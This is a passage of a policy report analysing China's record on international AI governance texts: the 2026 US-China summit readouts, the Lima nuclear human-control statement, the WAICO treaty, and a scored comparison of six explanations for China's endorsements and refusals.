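The difference matters most in the first two steps. Suppose software wrongly reports incoming missiles and recommends an immediate response, and a leader with ten minutes to decide approves it. This satisfies the Lima statement because a human made the decision. The Blueprint's endorsers would also want people involved in producing the warning, such as analysts who check it against other evidence. The gap between the texts is limited, however, because neither rules out using AI for early warning.

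The Lima wording is also ambiguous about automatic retaliation. A leader could switch on a system that would launch nuclear weapons if it later detected nuclear explosions on the country's territory. One could argue that the leader made the decision by switching the system on, or that the system makes it by launching. The first argument is harder to make under the Blueprint, because it refers to executing decisions.

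By accepting the Lima wording, China showed that it will say publicly, at the highest level, that a machine should not decide to start a nuclear war. This does not mean China would accept outside principles for early warning or command systems, and it probably abstained a year later when the UN General Assembly voted on a text about those systems.

### What each side reported in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI came up at each meeting. The table separates what both governments reported from what only one reported.

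| Meeting | Both governments | Only the American side | Only the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The two countries will hold talks on AI | A "protocol" to keep advanced models from non-state actors | The talks should help AI benefit the whole international community |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue, another exchange by or in November, and a channel for AI incidents | An agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" | The first exchange belonged to the trade consultations |
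| Shenzhen, November | Nothing specific on AI | Guardrails are good; humans should be involved in military decisions | Xi's call to keep AI under human control |

#### Beijing, May

China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May, four days after the visit ended, that the two presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". Trump had been less definite on his way home, saying that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

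US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side of the talks, described a more definite outcome. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Chinese statement, as Fudan University quotes it, mentions developing and governing AI but not a protocol. The scholars think Bessent's framing moved the discussion away from military rivalry and towards a subject both governments could accept, the threat from non-state actors. A promise to keep models from terrorists and criminals would not limit what either government does with its own models.

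In an interview reported by Reuters, Bessent also said that the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and then take them to the rest of the world. Beijing is unlikely to endorse that description of the talks, even if it wants to hold them.

The two governments' accounts of the summit also differed on other subjects. Liu (2026) compared the readouts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it. Davenport notes that the White House reported the leaders had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon, but Chinese statements did not confirm this.

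That example also shows why an omission from a Chinese readout is not a denial. In September, China's list of outcomes included the leaders' agreement that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. This was close in substance to the American version, but more softly worded. China had either agreed in the meantime or waited four months to confirm the earlier agreement.

#### Washington, September

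Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September, just before Xi's state visit, for a round of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence, reporting that the teams "also held dialogues" on it. Four days later a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024.

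Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters in July that the meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem, but that the officials might try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Neither government has published a definition since.

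Trump's description of China's position on AI is not a reliable guide to it. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported the same day that Xi had urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

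The two governments' written outcomes are much closer to each other. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China released its own list a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both. In each, the governments agree to a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

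The Americans call the first of these the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not a reference to machines far more capable than people. Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the term. The full Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" instead and includes no agreement on terminology.

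The difference in names is minor, but a shared text would have required the two governments to agree on one. Because they issued separate readouts, each could use the name it preferred without contradicting the other. The readouts also differ on the date. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and China promised it "in" November.

The incident channel is the most practical AI measure the two countries have agreed on. If one side's model caused serious harm or escaped its developer's control, a quick explanation could stop the other from mistaking an accident for an attack. But Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel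 or what would happen after an alert.

The channel is probably meant for civilian systems, or at least not mainly for weapons, because the trade negotiators worked on it and the Chinese list deals with military contacts separately. According to the list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the list does not connect that memorandum with AI.

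#### Shenzhen, November

Bessent raised expectations again before the third meeting. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the dialogue should include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In 2024 China very probably declined the Seoul ministerial statement, whose subject was close to testing before release. But exchanging practices is easier to accept, because a government can describe what it does without promising to change it.

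Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They talked for about an hour, shortly after Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, quotes him at length.

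If Bessent's account is accurate, this agreement goes well beyond the one reached in Lima, because it covers conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. But he described it in more than one way in the same interview. His first version applied to "any" military decision. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

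Under the first version, a drone that picks its own target with no human involved would break the agreement, but under the last, a commander could order an operation and then let thousands of such drones choose their targets. "Involved" is weaker than "control", the word the leaders used in Lima, because a person can be involved in a decision by approving whatever the software recommends.

China has not confirmed any of these versions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The sentence does not mention military decisions. It is a proposal by Xi, not an agreement, although the same readout records that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan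 for their relationship.

Trump was vaguer than Bessent. He said that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation of AI at the wider summit that day. The two remarks are compatible if he wants guardrails that the two governments choose for themselves.

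Bessent's claim is still plausible. Chinese officials have supported human control over "relevant weapon systems" for years, so Xi would have had little reason to object if Trump raised the subject. The Iran example also shows that Beijing may confirm a point months after Washington announces it. Most likely, the leaders spoke in general terms about keeping humans in charge, and Bessent restated this in more precise terms. For now, his claim is an American report of China's position and should not count as a Chinese commitment on military AI. A Chinese statement that used the word "military" would be enough to change that.

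That day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration that does not mention AI. In the full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks.

The declaration would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima sentence and get Russia to agree to it. It is not public whether anyone suggested this, and any of the three governments could have kept the sentence out. The text otherwise required little. Reuters notes that it gave no date for the nuclear dialogue, and that Putin said afterwards nobody would be forced to comply.

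### Whether the dialogue has met

China and the United States have held at least one session of the dialogue, in New York on 20 September, if the Chinese commerce ministry's description is accurate. The leaders formally announced the dialogue several days later, which explains why both governments referred to the "next" exchange. That exchange was due in November but had not happened as of 17 November, and by 5 December neither government had publicly reported a separate session.

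Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the governments may regard the leaders' own conversation as the November exchange. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which fits either possibility. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither government has published an agenda, a list of participants or a summary of what the officials discussed in September. There is no sign yet that the incident channel is working. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the military understanding would operate.

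### Why a leaders' understanding costs less than an endorsement

In Lima, China had to accept only one sentence, because two leaders can limit a statement to what they agree on. Endorsing the Blueprint would have meant accepting all twenty paragraphs.

A bilateral meeting also has no outside host. When China endorses a REAIM text, it joins an initiative that the Netherlands and South Korea started, alongside dozens of governments that mostly have close ties to Washington. By contrast, an agreement between Xi and an American president makes the two countries appear as equals, a benefit that the Blueprint could not bring Beijing. In May, scholars at Fudan University read Bessent's phrase "the two AI superpowers" as part of a first public American admission that China is a peer competitor in AI.

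There is also less follow-up than under the Blueprint. Governments that had endorsed it could expect questions at the next REAIM summit about what they had done. After Lima, only the United States was in a position to ask China such questions, and the talks in which it might have done so lapsed within months.

These advantages are also weaknesses. The two sides have not defined human control, so each can decide that its own systems already meet the standard. They have not agreed on a way to check, and inspecting another country's nuclear command software would be extremely difficult even if both sides wanted to. The Lima sentence doesn't appear in the Chinese readouts of September or November 2026, and it is unclear whether the Trump administration considers itself bound by Biden's statement.

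A leaders' statement has one advantage over a summit endorsement. Xi commands China's armed forces and could order them to follow the Lima principle, whereas a foreign ministry official led the delegation in Seoul. There is no public evidence that he has given that order, or that he needed to, since nothing suggests that China planned to let a machine decide on nuclear use.

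## The texts and organisations China has launched itself

China's signatures on other governments' declarations show what it will accept, but its own texts are better evidence of what it wants because it chose their subjects. China also gives up little by issuing them, since it mostly uses them to ask other countries to do things or to stop doing them. The main non-binding texts date from 2023 to 2025.

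| Date | Text | Who produced it | Governments that joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China alone | None listed |
| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance | World AI Conference, hosted by China | None listed |
| July 2025 | BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance | BRICS members, with Brazil in the chair | The BRICS members |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | China, at the next year's conference | None listed |

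Only the BRICS statement has identifiable backers. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Brazil chaired it in 2025, so the statement is weaker evidence of China's own preferences than the other three. Many governments sent officials to the Shanghai conferences, but attending a conference does not mean endorsing its outcome text.

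In July 2026 China went further and founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which rests on a signed treaty.

### What the four texts ask for

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It is still China's standard statement on the subject, and China submitted it to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025 (China, 2025). According to its preamble, AI brings risks that are hard to foresee, and governments should give equal weight to development and security.

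#### Sovereignty

In the Initiative, China asks countries that supply AI products abroad to respect the buying country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs. The Action Plan lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles, and the BRICS leaders endorsed "digital sovereignty", including each state's right to regulate AI at home. Respect for sovereignty protects small countries from powerful foreign suppliers, but also gives governments grounds to reject outside criticism of how they use AI on their own citizens.

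China has since extended the idea to choosing suppliers. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) describes a paper that China submitted to UN talks on cybersecurity in July 2026. In it, China argues that every country may choose its own AI technologies, products and services, and that none should have to take sides. The draft American letter that Reuters saw a few weeks later pressed countries to take sides.

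#### Access to technology and export controls

The Initiative says that all countries should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. China also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the disruption of supply chains through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips the day before Xi announced the Initiative.

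The two conference texts are milder. The Shanghai Declaration favours avoiding technical barriers and distributing AI infrastructure fairly. The later text, which Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives in full, describes AI as "an international public good". The 2026 position paper is harsher again and criticises severed supply chains and exclusive arrangements.

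Asia Times (2026) quotes Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, who names access to technology and the easing of export controls among the issues China "truly cares about". Chen does not speak for the government, but these documents support the claim. China complains about access in its AI texts from 2023 to 2026 and, in milder terms, in the UN resolution on capacity-building that it led in 2024.

#### Safety

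On safety, China's texts overlap most with those of Western governments. The Initiative calls for risk-based testing and assessment, AI that always remains under human control, and systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also calls for countries to cooperate in keeping AI from terrorists and organised criminals. The Shanghai Declaration repeats most of this, and the Action Plan adds emergency arrangements and the sharing of information about threats.

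None of these texts sets a threshold of unacceptable risk, gives a deadline or requires a developer to accept outside evaluation. They are therefore less demanding than the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024, which China very probably declined. The 2026 position paper comes closer to that statement by calling for a global standard and system for testing the cybersecurity risk of large AI models. Tao and Sun do not report who would run the tests. A system run by each government for its own companies would be much easier for Beijing to accept than one with foreign evaluators.

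#### Military use

The Initiative is the only one of the four texts with a clause on military AI. It asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible, a request the Chinese delegation repeated at the Seoul military summit in 2024. China otherwise addresses military AI in separate papers and speeches. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports the latest of these. Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told a UN committee in October that China had four principles: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. Differentiated regulation fits China's earlier division of autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

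#### The BRICS statement

The BRICS leaders adopted their statement in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and better access to the technology for developing countries, both long-standing Chinese positions. They also called for protecting copyright holders from AI developers who use their work without authorisation. There is little about copyright in China's own texts, so this point probably came from Brazil or another member.

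India joined this statement and later signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, so a country that endorses language about digital sovereignty is not necessarily aligned with China.

### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, on the day China released the Action Plan. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is not a UN body.

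#### Who signed

Published totals range from 28 to 38. Asia Times reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, which matches the 29 original signatories minus China. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to China Central Television (2026). Xinhua (2026) reported that by 9 November the foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members, but the ministry did not name the one added since July. The table follows the list of 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European standards office in China. That list includes Russia among the Asian countries.

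| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
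| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No member of the G7 or the European Union is on the list. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, all members of BRICS, are also missing. India's absence is more notable because the other nine members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group in which China and Russia are the leading powers, have all signed WAICO's agreement. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* translates a declaration in which the group's leaders agreed to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards". WAICO's agreement has almost the same phrase.

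Most of the governments that came to Shanghai left without signing the agreement. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations at the conference that opened the next day. Because the agreement is open to every state, some of these governments may have declined it. Others may need more time, as the eight late signatures suggest.

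#### What members take on

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: making AI available to all, building an open and non-discriminatory environment for its development, narrowing the gap in access, and dealing with risks. Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions, which are to match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, help members build skills, encourage open-source work, and "align and coordinate" members' strategies, rules and technical standards. WAICO is also meant to support the UN's work on AI governance.

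Members' clearest duty is to pay an annual contribution. The scale is based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, and the Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. It may also earn revenue from cooperative projects. These rules keep membership cheap for poor countries, but they would also allow Chinese companies to finance a large part of the work.

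Magliveras describes no limits on AI systems, such as banned uses, required tests or a duty to report incidents. Members could later agree on standards, and he thinks these might even include binding principles and guidelines. But the verbs "align", "coordinate" and "share" are a weak basis for a power to bind members, and it is unclear whether a member that voted against a standard would have to follow it.

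#### How WAICO decides

Every member has a seat on the Council, which can take decisions only when at least two-thirds of members are present. It first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision passes with the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. The table shows the smallest majority that could pass a decision if everyone present votes.

| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed |
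|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras gives slightly lower figures: 13 votes with 29 members and one vote with three. But with three members, one vote is less than two-thirds of the two present, so it would be enough only if the other member present abstained.

Under these rules China has no veto, unlike in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, so a large enough majority could outvote it. The risk is small for now, because the organisation deals only with civilian AI and most members hope for Chinese technology or training.

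#### Entry into force and withdrawal

The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. According to the published decision, China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, less than four months after the signing. The foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify it. No other ratification is known, so the agreement is probably not yet in force, and the 38 "founding members" are, strictly speaking, signatories.

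If WAICO started with three members, it would struggle to claim that it speaks for the developing world. Magliveras warns that its future will be uncertain unless ratifications increase substantially. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but must still pay what it already owes.

### The capacity-building plan and its progress report

In September 2024 China published its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Its five aims cover infrastructure, industrial uses, skills, data and safety. In the plan, China also promises to hold ten training and seminar programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. This is a promise that outsiders can check, which is rare in China's AI texts.

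China released a progress report on this plan in October 2026, at a forum on global governance in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) includes comments on the report by Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson. He argued that global governance cannot become fairer unless developing countries gain more capacity and a stronger voice, and that every country has a right to the basic capabilities it needs to develop AI independently. Xinhua's account of his comments does not mention safety, the plan's fifth aim.

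China published this report voluntarily. It covers training and aid, where China can present itself as a provider and where success does not restrict its own developers. The plan also complicates the pattern in the civilian summit texts, where China endorsed the vaguer declarations and is absent from the more specific ones. It shows that Beijing will make a promise with a number and a deadline when it picks the subject and the promise is to help other countries.

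### Which clauses overlap

The table compares China's own texts with those that Western governments led or mostly shaped, including the Bletchley Declaration, the two Seoul summit texts of May 2024, the military AI summit texts and the Council of Europe convention. A "yes" means that at least one text in the group contains the clause.

| Clause | China's texts | Western-led texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human control or oversight of AI | Yes | Yes |
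| Risk assessment and testing | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping AI from terrorists or other non-state actors | Yes | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | Yes | Yes |
| An equal right of all countries to develop AI | Yes | No |
| Opposition to technological monopolies and coercive measures | Yes | No |
| The UN as the main channel for AI governance | Yes | No |
| Protection of democracy | No | Yes |
| Outside evaluation of frontier models | No | Yes |
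| Human control over nuclear use | No | Yes |

The clauses found only in China's texts concern relations between states, especially what the United States may withhold from other countries. Two of the three clauses found only in Western-led texts would let outsiders judge how a government rules or how safe its companies' models are. The Council of Europe convention, for example, has human rights, democracy and the rule of law in its title.

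The shared clauses differ in ways the table doesn't show. Both groups of texts support testing, but the ministers in Seoul wanted outsiders involved, while China usually leaves open who does the testing. China's own AI texts have no nuclear clause, but Xi accepted a narrow one in his talks with Joe Biden.

### A bid for influence or a remedy for exclusion

Critics see these initiatives, especially WAICO, as a bid for influence among developing countries. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending and construction abroad, and asks whether members will in practice adopt Chinese-led standards. Magliveras reports a suggestion that China will use WAICO to influence discussions at the UN.

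WAICO's design gives these concerns some basis. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, and its platform for matching supply with demand will probably bring business to Chinese companies, since few other members have competitive AI industries. Standards matter too, because a country that builds its public services around one supplier's technical rules finds it expensive to switch later. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. When China presented the idea in 2025, foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu expected the organisation to begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. SESEC's list of WAICO's current priorities starts with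 capacity-building instead.

WAICO has not started work, so there is no evidence yet that it has imposed anything. Its members Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which is tied to the OECD and does not include China.

Beijing says developing countries had too little say in earlier forums. Xi called WAICO a response to "the call of the Global South", according to Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) described developing countries as badly under-represented in AI governance.

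This is largely correct for the years up to 2024. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries, most of them developing, took part in none. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the Global Partnership started in 2020 with fifteen founding members. India and Mexico were the only developing countries among them. The partnership now has 46 member countries and the European Union.

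The complaint is weaker for 2026. More than twice as many countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration as have signed the WAICO agreement, and every UN member can join the new global dialogue on AI. WAICO therefore does little to bring more countries into discussions of AI. Its contribution is to offer training and technology, which many developing countries want. China is well placed to shape WAICO's agenda, so it can gain influence by meeting a real need.

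The Council's first disputes will be a better test of the critics' view than its membership list. It will look less like an instrument of Beijing if it adopts a standard that Chinese companies dislike or directs a large contract to a non-Chinese supplier.

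## Testing the explanations against the record

China rarely explains why it declines to support an AI text, so analysts infer its motives from what the declined texts have in common. Most are trying to explain only China's refusal to support the Blueprint for Action in September 2024, and almost any theory can fit one case. A harder test is to apply each explanation to every text China could have supported, including those it did support, and count how often its prediction matches China's decision.

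### Six explanations and who holds them

Outsiders can test an explanation only if it depends on something they can look up. Each of the six explanations below is therefore based on a feature of a text. If an explanation is right, we would expect China to withhold support (by declining the text or abstaining in a vote) when the feature is present and to give support when it is absent.

| Explanation | China withholds support when |
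|---|---|
| Military use | the text deals with AI in weapons, armed forces or military command |
| Specific action | the text sets governments a definite task, such as a procedure or a deadline, beyond principles and more talks |
| Allied forum | the United States or one of its treaty allies convened the forum, outside the UN |
| Nuclear weapons | the text has a clause on nuclear weapons |
| Disclosure | governments are to share information about their own systems or practices, or back outside evaluation, even voluntarily |
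| Rival's gain | the United States stays out, so it could benefit from China's restraint without showing any itself |

This test is stricter than most analysts intend their explanations to meet. An analyst can think China declined to endorse the Blueprint because of its nuclear clause without believing that nuclear clauses explain every refusal.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada gives the usual military explanation, reporting that some observers suspect China stayed out of the Blueprint so that it could bring AI into its armed forces as fast as the United States. On this account, American chip restrictions have already slowed China, so Beijing is wary of any framework that might slow it further. The foundation also supports the forum explanation. It thinks China prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements Beijing sees as dominated by the West, and notes that the Chinese delegation in Seoul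 pointed to China's own Global AI Governance Initiative.

The explanation that China declines declarations calling for specific action depends on the Blueprint being more demanding than the Call to Action, which China had endorsed in 2023. According to Lee, in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, the Blueprint had "more practical guidelines", and RSIS called it a step up, but neither gives this as China's reason for declining. The closest thing to direct support is Yasmin Afina's remark in 2026 that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

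The nuclear explanation has the most explicit backing. Just Security called the nuclear clause the main reason for China's refusal, and GZERO Media presented the refusal as a Chinese decision about nuclear weapons. RSIS argues more generally that nuclear-armed states do not want anyone to set conditions on their arsenals. China's state-run China Daily (2024) also singled out human control over nuclear weapons as one of the details the Blueprint had added.

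Chinese writers offer support for the other explanations, though none of them speaks for the government. In a Beijing Daily commentary summarised by Geopolitechs, the reporter Jin Liang argues that military AI involves defence secrets, which makes any international rule very hard to verify and enforce. This supports the disclosure explanation. Jin adds that each power worries that rivals will "free-ride" on its restraint or break their promises, and calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better if both held back but each does best if only the other does. This second argument supports the explanation based on a rival's gain.

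Scholars at Fudan University describe similar reasoning about the chip trade, though they do not discuss the declined declarations. Since January 2026, American rules have required that advanced chips sold to China pass through the United States for testing and that the US government receive a share of the revenue. The scholars report Chinese fears that someone could tamper with the chips or install backdoors in transit. They also argue that accepting these terms could amount to recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. A government that thinks this way about chips may well object to American-led AI declarations and to outside inspection. Even so, the scholars describe China as willing to discuss AI safety.

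The rival's gain is the hardest of the six explanations to define. If any benefit to Washington counts, an analyst can always find one after a refusal, and the explanation can never fail. The record contradicts a stricter version, that China declines whatever Washington sponsors, because China co-sponsored the American UN resolution of March 2024 and accepted in Lima a principle that American officials had been pressing on it. Jin's free-riding argument is better to test, since it depends on whether the United States accepts the same text.

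### Why the three best-known cases are not enough

Most accounts of China's record rely on three texts: the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris summit statement, which China endorsed, and the Blueprint, which it declined. The Blueprint concerns military AI, has a nuclear clause and encourages governments to exchange information. The other two texts have none of these features. The military, nuclear and disclosure explanations therefore all fit the three outcomes, and so does the specific-action explanation if Lee's description of the Blueprint is right. These cases don't show which difference mattered to Beijing, or whether it took a combination of them.

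The three cases do count against the remaining explanations. Allies of the United States convened all three summits, so the forum explanation wrongly predicts that China would refuse to endorse the statements at Bletchley and in Paris. The rival's-gain explanation also fails for Paris, where China endorsed the statement and the United States refused it, and for the Blueprint, which the United States endorsed and China did not.

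Comparing the Blueprint for Action with the Call to Action, instead of with Bletchley and Paris, removes one difference, since both REAIM texts are military. But negotiators added both the nuclear clause and the confidence-building language to the Blueprint, so at least two explanations remain possible.

### Sixteen texts and six predictions

The table below covers sixteen decisions. They are the endorsements, refusals and votes for which China's own act is known or can be inferred with some confidence, plus two understandings with the United States that both governments reported. The table leaves out:

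- texts that were not offered to China or for which an offer is unconfirmed, including the Paris Call
- China's own texts
- texts adopted by consensus, because not objecting is too weak a sign of support
- UN votes in which China's position is unknown, such as the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, which the Assembly adopted with 166 votes in favour (United Nations)

China's abstention on the resolution about AI in nuclear command systems had been only probable, because the UN's account did not name the states that abstained. However, RSIS states that every nuclear-armed country either voted against the resolution or abstained, and China is not among the nine opponents the UN lists, so it must have abstained. The least certain entry in the record is the Seoul ministerial statement, which China very probably declined.

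Each cell gives a prediction. "Out" means the feature is present and the explanation predicts that China withholds support. "In" means the explanation predicts support. A cross marks a wrong prediction. The last six rows date from after February 2025.

| Text | Military use | Specific action | Allied forum | Nuclear weapons | Disclosure | Rival's gain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | Out ✗ | In | Out ✗ | In | In | In | In |
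| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | In | In | Out ✗ | In | In | In | In |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Out | Out | Out | In ✗ | Out | In ✗ | Out |
| UN, autonomous weapons, 2023 | Out | In ✗ | In ✗ | In ✗ | In ✗ | In ✗ | Out |
| UN, safe and trustworthy AI, 2024 | In | In | In | In | In | In | In |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | In ✗ | Out | Out | In ✗ | Out | In ✗ | Out |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Out | In ✗ | Out | Out | Out | In ✗ | Out |
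| Lima statement, 2024 | Out ✗ | In | In | Out ✗ | In | In | In |
| UN, military AI, 2024 | Out ✗ | In | In | In | In | In | In |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | In | In | Out ✗ | In | In | Out ✗ | In |
| UN, autonomous weapons, 2025 | Out | In ✗ | In ✗ | In ✗ | In ✗ | Out | Out |
| UN, military AI, 2025 | Out ✗ | In | In | In | In | Out ✗ | In |
| UN, AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Out | In ✗ | In ✗ | Out | In ✗ | Out | Out |
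| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Out | Out | Out | In ✗ | Out | Out | Out |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | In | In | In | In | In | In | In |
| US-China AI incident channel, 2026 | In | Out ✗ | In | In | Out ✗ | In | In |

The US-led Political Declaration counts as disclosure because its endorsers undertake to release appropriate information about how they apply it. The incident channel also counts, because a government that sends an alert would be disclosing a failure at home to the other government. General appeals to companies to be open do not count. If they did, the Bletchley Declaration would qualify too. The two understandings with Washington do not count as allied forums, because China was one of only two parties and could shape what it agreed to. The entry for AI in nuclear command is based on the resolution's central demand for human control, which is a standard for governments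 to meet rather than a definite task.

### The scores

| Explanation | Up to February 2025 (10 texts) | After February 2025 (6 texts) | Total (16) | Total with two Blueprint codings reversed | Total without abstentions (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | 6 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Specific action | 8 | 3 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Allied forum | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
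| Disclosure | 9 | 3 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Rival's gain | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Always predicting support | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

No single feature explains China's record. The disclosure explanation scores highest, but only narrowly. All six explanations score between 10 and 12, while always predicting that China would support a text, without reading it, would score nine.

The later texts test these explanations more fairly, because analysts developed most of the explanations already knowing about the 2024 refusal. Disclosure's score drops sharply on these texts, from nine out of ten to three out of six, while the scores for military use and the rival's gain rise. But there are only six later texts, so one different decision would change a score by a sixth. For the free-riding argument, only New Delhi and the incident channel are new tests, because Jin's commentary appeared after the A Coruña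 summit.

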